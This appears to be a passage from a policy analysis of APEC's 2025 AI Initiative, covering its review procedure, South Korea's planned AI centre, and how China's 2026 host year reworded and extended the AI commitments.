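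MLex, a regulatory news service, was less enthusiastic. It reported that the summit had closed "without huge triumphs but with a consensus to keep pursuing consensus", though it too considered holding 21 economies together an achievement. Park Sung-hoon, chief spokesman for South Korea's main opposition party, welcomed the Gyeongju Declaration but hoped it would not "remain a mere formality". Heo Yoon, a trade professor at Sogang University in Seoul, was more pessimistic in Gulf Daily News, but he was discussing the decline of the multilateral trade order.

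APEC officials rate the Initiative more highly. Eduardo Pedrosa, who heads the Secretariat, called it "a practical framework" for sharing expertise and building capability, according to APEC. It is practical in that almost any useful project on AI skills fits under it. But it doesn't help governments choose between projects, because its twelve actions are not ranked by importance.

### Could APEC have agreed on more?

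The best defence of the Initiative is that APEC could not have adopted anything stronger, because it works by consensus and includes both the United States and China. The trade negotiations support this. Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch AI for all vision, adopt Gyeongju Declaration* (2025) noted that the wording on the World Trade Organization that leaders dropped in Gyeongju had appeared in every APEC declaration since 2021. Leaders who could not agree to keep wording they had all approved the year before would surely not have agreed on new common rules for AI.

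The defence works less well for the missing words, since ministers accepted language on safety and risk in Incheon and again in Chengdu.

The need for agreement among the United States, China and Russia is least convincing as an explanation for the initiative's lack of targets. All three were already members in 2000, when APEC set an internet access goal with a number and a date. Relations between them were easier then, and some governments might now resist any numerical target for AI. But a target need not involve regulation. Leaders could have aimed for half of the economies to publish a readiness review by 2028, or for a set number of officials from poorer members to receive training. Neither target would have required the United States or China to change a law, and the first would have cost very little.

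The Bennett School of Public Policy argued that building capacity is a way of governing AI, because rules achieve little in an economy that lacks the people to apply them. In Papua New Guinea, for example, a strict AI law would need inspectors and engineers whom the state does not yet employ. By that argument, the Initiative's emphasis on training is sensible, and its lack of rules matters less than critics suggest. But the argument also sets a demanding standard, since someone has to pay for the training and it has to reach actual people.

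## Carrying out the Initiative and checking progress

The Initiative sets up no new APEC body and comes with no APEC budget. Its fifth paragraph gives the work to groups that already exist. In the text that APEC published, the procedure has five steps:

1. APEC's committees and working groups build the Initiative into their own strategies and work plans, "where appropriate".
2. They tell the DESG and TELWG what they are doing.
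3. The DESG and TELWG review progress at a joint meeting each year, looking at the work of individual economies and of APEC as a whole.
4. The DESG consults the TELWG and other groups, then adds the results to its annual report on AIDER, which goes to the last senior officials' meeting of the year.
5. A final review follows in 2030.

The groups should also work with ABAC and the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council, a network of researchers, business people and officials, but paragraph 5 gives neither a role in the reviews. The paragraph also contains no reporting form, list of indicators or promise to publish the results. An official preparing for the joint meeting therefore has to decide what counts as progress and how to prove it.

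### Where the procedure can fail

The first step is optional, so a group that ignores the Initiative breaks no rule, and its absence is easy to miss in a long report. A reader can find missing groups by listing those whose help each goal needs and checking the report for them. Goal C concerns power supply and investment, so a DESG report with dozens of training workshops but nothing from energy or finance officials would suggest that a third of the Initiative had stalled.

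Self-reporting is a bigger problem. Governments report on their own projects to groups they sit on, and nobody outside checks the reports, as happens in APEC's privacy certification. The need for consensus makes frank reporting even harder, because any economy can object to an unflattering sentence about itself. A sign of this problem would be a review that gives the number of events and participants but mentions no project that failed or ran late.

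Progress reports can also credit the Initiative with older work, since APEC groups were already holding AI workshops before it was adopted. Start dates help to identify such work. If an economy launched a training scheme in 2024 and reports it in 2026, the Initiative can't have caused the scheme, though it may have led the government to expand it.

Paragraph 5 also doesn't call for starting figures, which will matter most in 2030. By then, AI use will almost certainly have grown in all 21 economies, with or without the Initiative, just as internet use grew during AIDER. A survey of small firms in 2029 won't show how many used AI in 2025. The voluntary readiness reviews could supply a baseline, but only for economies that carry them out early and publish the numbers.

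A labour ministry reporting on retraining could satisfy the procedure by writing "We trained 2,000 workers in AI skills." The entry would be much more useful to a reviewer if it also gave the budget, the start date, and the number of trainees in work a year later, alongside the number for similar workers who had no training. These data take little effort to collect if the ministry plans for them at the start, but it may be unable to collect them afterwards.

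The last risk comes from the change of host economy each year. A new host might drop AI from its priorities or not convene the digital ministers, or leaders might stop mentioning the Initiative. APEC had listed no host for 2029, when groups should be gathering evidence for the final review.

### The Asia-Pacific AI Center

South Korea's centre is the only new institution in the Initiative, so its progress should be the easiest to check. An evaluator needs to know who operates it, where it is, what its budget is and when it opens. As of December 2026, these facts are hard to find in public sources. The first place to look is South Korea's AI action plan for 2026–2028, followed by the government's annual budgets.

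An unnamed APEC official told Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* that some countries had opposed South Korea's AI centre, and credited the final agreement to the all-night efforts of a South Korean official, Oh Hyun-joo. If this is right, AI was harder to agree on in the last hours at Gyeongju than press reports suggested at the time, since they attributed the delay to trade. It might also explain why the Initiative describes the centre as South Korea's own project and mentions "similar initiatives" by others. But the account comes from one anonymous official, who did not name the countries that objected.

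The centre is easy to confuse with an AI hub that South Korea also plans to host. The government signed a letter of intent for the hub with six UN agencies in March 2026, according to Gokce (2026), in *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with 6 UN Agencies*. The hub would bring UN bodies together with South Korean ministries and companies to work on global problems, while the centre is for training and information-sharing in the Asia-Pacific. The government could house the two together or merge them, but until it announces such a plan, news about the hub is not evidence that the centre exists.

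The centre will have begun to do what the Initiative describes when officials, teachers or business owners from other economies attend its courses. An opening ceremony alone would not be enough. A yearly count of participants by home economy would show whether poorer members get places.

### What China added in Chengdu

China kept AI on the agenda as APEC host in 2026. In December 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, listed AI first under "Innovation", one of three priorities for the host year, according to NCAPEC's *APEC Korea 2025 Conclusion and APEC China 2026* (2025). Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry and information technology, chaired a meeting of digital and AI ministers in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. A High-Level Forum on AI followed the next day and issued its own statement.

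These two texts, and the two that leaders adopted in Shenzhen in November, deal with several subjects that the Initiative leaves out.

| Subject | Chengdu Statement, 23 July | Forum statement, 24 July | Shenzhen Outlook, 19 November | Shenzhen technology statement, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual term | "digital technologies and AI" | "AI" | "digital and emerging technologies" | "digital and emerging technologies" |
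| Open-source models | Encouraged, with "strong security assurance" | Encouraged, on the same condition | Absent | Absent |
| Data flows | "facilitating the flow of data" | "cross-border data flows, which are critical to AI development" | "facilitating the flow of data across borders" | Absent |
| Deliberate misuse | Of "AI and other emerging technologies" | Absent, though it mentions "policies that address risks" | Of "digital and emerging technologies" | Absent |
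| Follow-up | DESG, TELWG and other groups to explore further uses | AI policy dialogues at DESG plenaries | None specific to AI | Human resources group, with results in the senior officials' annual report on economic and technical cooperation |

Open-source models are the clearest addition. Their developers publish them for others to download, run and adapt, which suits an economy that cannot afford to build its own. A ministry could, for example, adapt one to a local language without asking the developer's permission. The condition about security matters because a developer has little control over a model after releasing it.

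Ministers and the forum returned to data flows, which leaders had left out of the Initiative. The forum's text, APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), justifies including them on the grounds that AI development depends on them. Neither the ministers' text nor the forum's creates a way to move data, and an economy with strict limits on transfers can keep them.

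The wording on misuse covers deliberate harm, such as a fraudster cloning a voice, but not cases where an AI system harms people through an unintended mistake. Ministers focused on online scams, expressing "deep concern" about them, and asked economies to share information and support innovation that reduces the risks.

The Chengdu Statement also addresses the Initiative's goal on skills by recommending technical assistance and AI training for policymakers, who need to understand a system before they buy or regulate it. Ministers encouraged economies to share AI knowledge and technologies voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms".

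The forum's promise of AI dialogues at DESG plenaries is the easiest of these results to verify, because the DESG's agendas will show whether the dialogues took place. The dialogues would not replace the progress review, because officials can discuss new developments in AI without asking what any economy has done since 2025.

CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* described the Chengdu commitments as part of the Initiative and expected more discussion of implementation when ministers meet in Viet Nam in 2027. This slightly overstates the connection, since the ministers cited the Initiative once, as one of the plans that guide them. They wrote nothing about the Viet Nam meeting except that they looked forward to it.

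### How "AI" became "digital and emerging technologies"

China, the host, also wanted leaders to adopt something on AI. When senior officials met in Dalian in August, its proposals included an outcome on AI, according to APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026). Four days before the leaders met in November, China was still seeking practical results on AI, EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026) reported. On 17 November, Chen Xu, who chaired the senior officials, said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI-related issues, according to AsiaOne.

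Two days later, leaders adopted a Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity. In the English text from APEC (2026), "AI" appears only in the Initiative's name.

Some sentences in the 2026 text closely follow the Initiative but replace "AI" with "digital and emerging technologies". In 2025 leaders wanted training to reflect "the varying levels of digital and AI literacy and foundational AI knowledge". In 2026 the same passage refers to "digital and emerging technologies literacy and foundational digital and emerging technologies knowledge". Likewise, the 2025 text wanted workers to "navigate the AI transition", while the 2026 text refers to a "digital and emerging technologies transition". These awkward phrases look like late substitutions, but they don't show who asked for the change or why. A full comparison with China's proposal would require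 the draft that China circulated. Without it, one can say only that China, as host, sought an outcome on AI and that leaders adopted one with a broader name.

In the new statement, which deals with jobs, leaders promised to protect workers' rights and encouraged the use of technology to make work safer and to match job seekers with vacancies. The word "rights" never appears in the Initiative, but much of the statement fits the Initiative's action on the workforce, so a labour ministry can cite both texts for the same project.

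Reporting will be harder because the leaders gave follow-up to APEC's Human Resources Development Working Group. The working group's results will go into the senior officials' annual report on economic and technical cooperation, while the Initiative's results go into the DESG's report on AIDER. A reviewer could therefore count a retraining project twice if it appears in both reports, or miss it if it appears only in the one they don't read. The two groups could prevent this by agreeing on a shared list of projects.

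### The Outlook and the Declaration

In the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook*, the meeting's general text, leaders commended APEC's efforts to "advance discussions" on digital and emerging technologies, citing the Initiative as the example, and endorsed the technology statement as a way to continue the work. Donald Trump attended this time.

The Chinese version in 川观新闻 warns of the misuse of AI and other emerging technologies, whereas the English version in APEC (2026) warns of the misuse of "digital and emerging technologies". Officials writing in English who want a source that names AI should cite the Chengdu Statement.

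The Outlook is somewhat more useful for the Initiative's third goal. Leaders wrote that they "will continue to invest" in infrastructure for these technologies, which is firmer than the Initiative's "encourage", although they named no sum. The Chinese text adds support for a reliable and affordable energy supply for digital technologies and lets each economy choose its own energy mix. None of the four texts from China's year as host mentions the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping had promoted in Gyeongju.

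The Outlook's title has caused some confusion. China had been working towards a "Shenzhen Declaration", and its state news agency first reported that leaders had adopted a declaration, according to *APEC联合宣言一改惯例改称《展望》 重申维护供应链韧性* (2026) in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The published text was called an Outlook, and officials gave no reason. Lianhe Zaobao also cited a Nikkei report that APEC's website had briefly listed the Outlook among past leaders' declarations and then removed it.

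That series now includes a page headed "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration" (APEC, 2026). The Declaration is very probably the same text as the Outlook, since the leaders adopted only one general document in Shenzhen, and the others dealt with trade, connectivity and innovation. Anyone quoting the Declaration should still compare its wording with the Outlook's. The change of name makes no legal difference, because neither document is binding.

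### Reviews and projects in the first year

None of the four texts from 2026 mentions a readiness review or gives the findings of a progress review. The Chengdu ministers praised the "significant achievements" of the DESG and TELWG and noted APEC projects on subjects such as digital infrastructure and security, but they did not name any project or link any to the Initiative. These omissions are weak evidence that no reviews have begun, since statements by ministers and leaders seldom list individual studies and an economy may have started a review without announcing it.

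Better evidence would come from working documents. On the Initiative's timetable, the first joint review fell in 2026, with results due at the concluding senior officials' meeting that November. The main document to check is therefore the DESG's annual report for 2026, which should show whether the joint meeting took place, which economies sent information and whether anyone reported a readiness review. APEC's project database can show which project proposals cite the Initiative and how much money those projects received. If the DESG report has no section on the Initiative, the procedure will have failed in its first year, even if many useful AI projects are under way.

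### How observers judged the follow-through

Chinese officials emphasised the amount of activity. Chen Xu said that China's year had already included more than 300 meetings and activities with almost 7,000 participants, according to Shenzhen Government Online (2026). These figures cover all of APEC's work, from food security to health, with no separate count for AI. State media were also supportive, but China Daily's *Dalian meeting further boosts APEC cooperation* (2026) mostly reported calls by officials and delegates for stronger cooperation on AI and trade. These calls show interest in the subject but are not an assessment of what APEC had done.

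Commentators outside China were less enthusiastic. In *Shenzhen APEC*, a column for India's Deccan Chronicle, Singh (2026) gave credit for all 21 economies taking part and adopting a common text, but considered the summit well hosted rather than a breakthrough. He noted that China listed 50 outcomes from its year as host. That count has the same weakness as the DESG's tallies, because a workshop and a funded programme can each count as one item.

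In *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, Zhu (2026) found "more pomp and circumstance than substance". He was judging the whole summit, above all a meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin. He did not discuss the Initiative, but his remarks on technology are relevant to it. Shortly before the summit, the American government had moved ahead with a rule to stop Chinese firms from reaching advanced AI chips through data centres in third countries. An APEC economy that rents out such data centres could lose customers and investors because of the rule, and the Initiative's dialogue on investment cannot change that.
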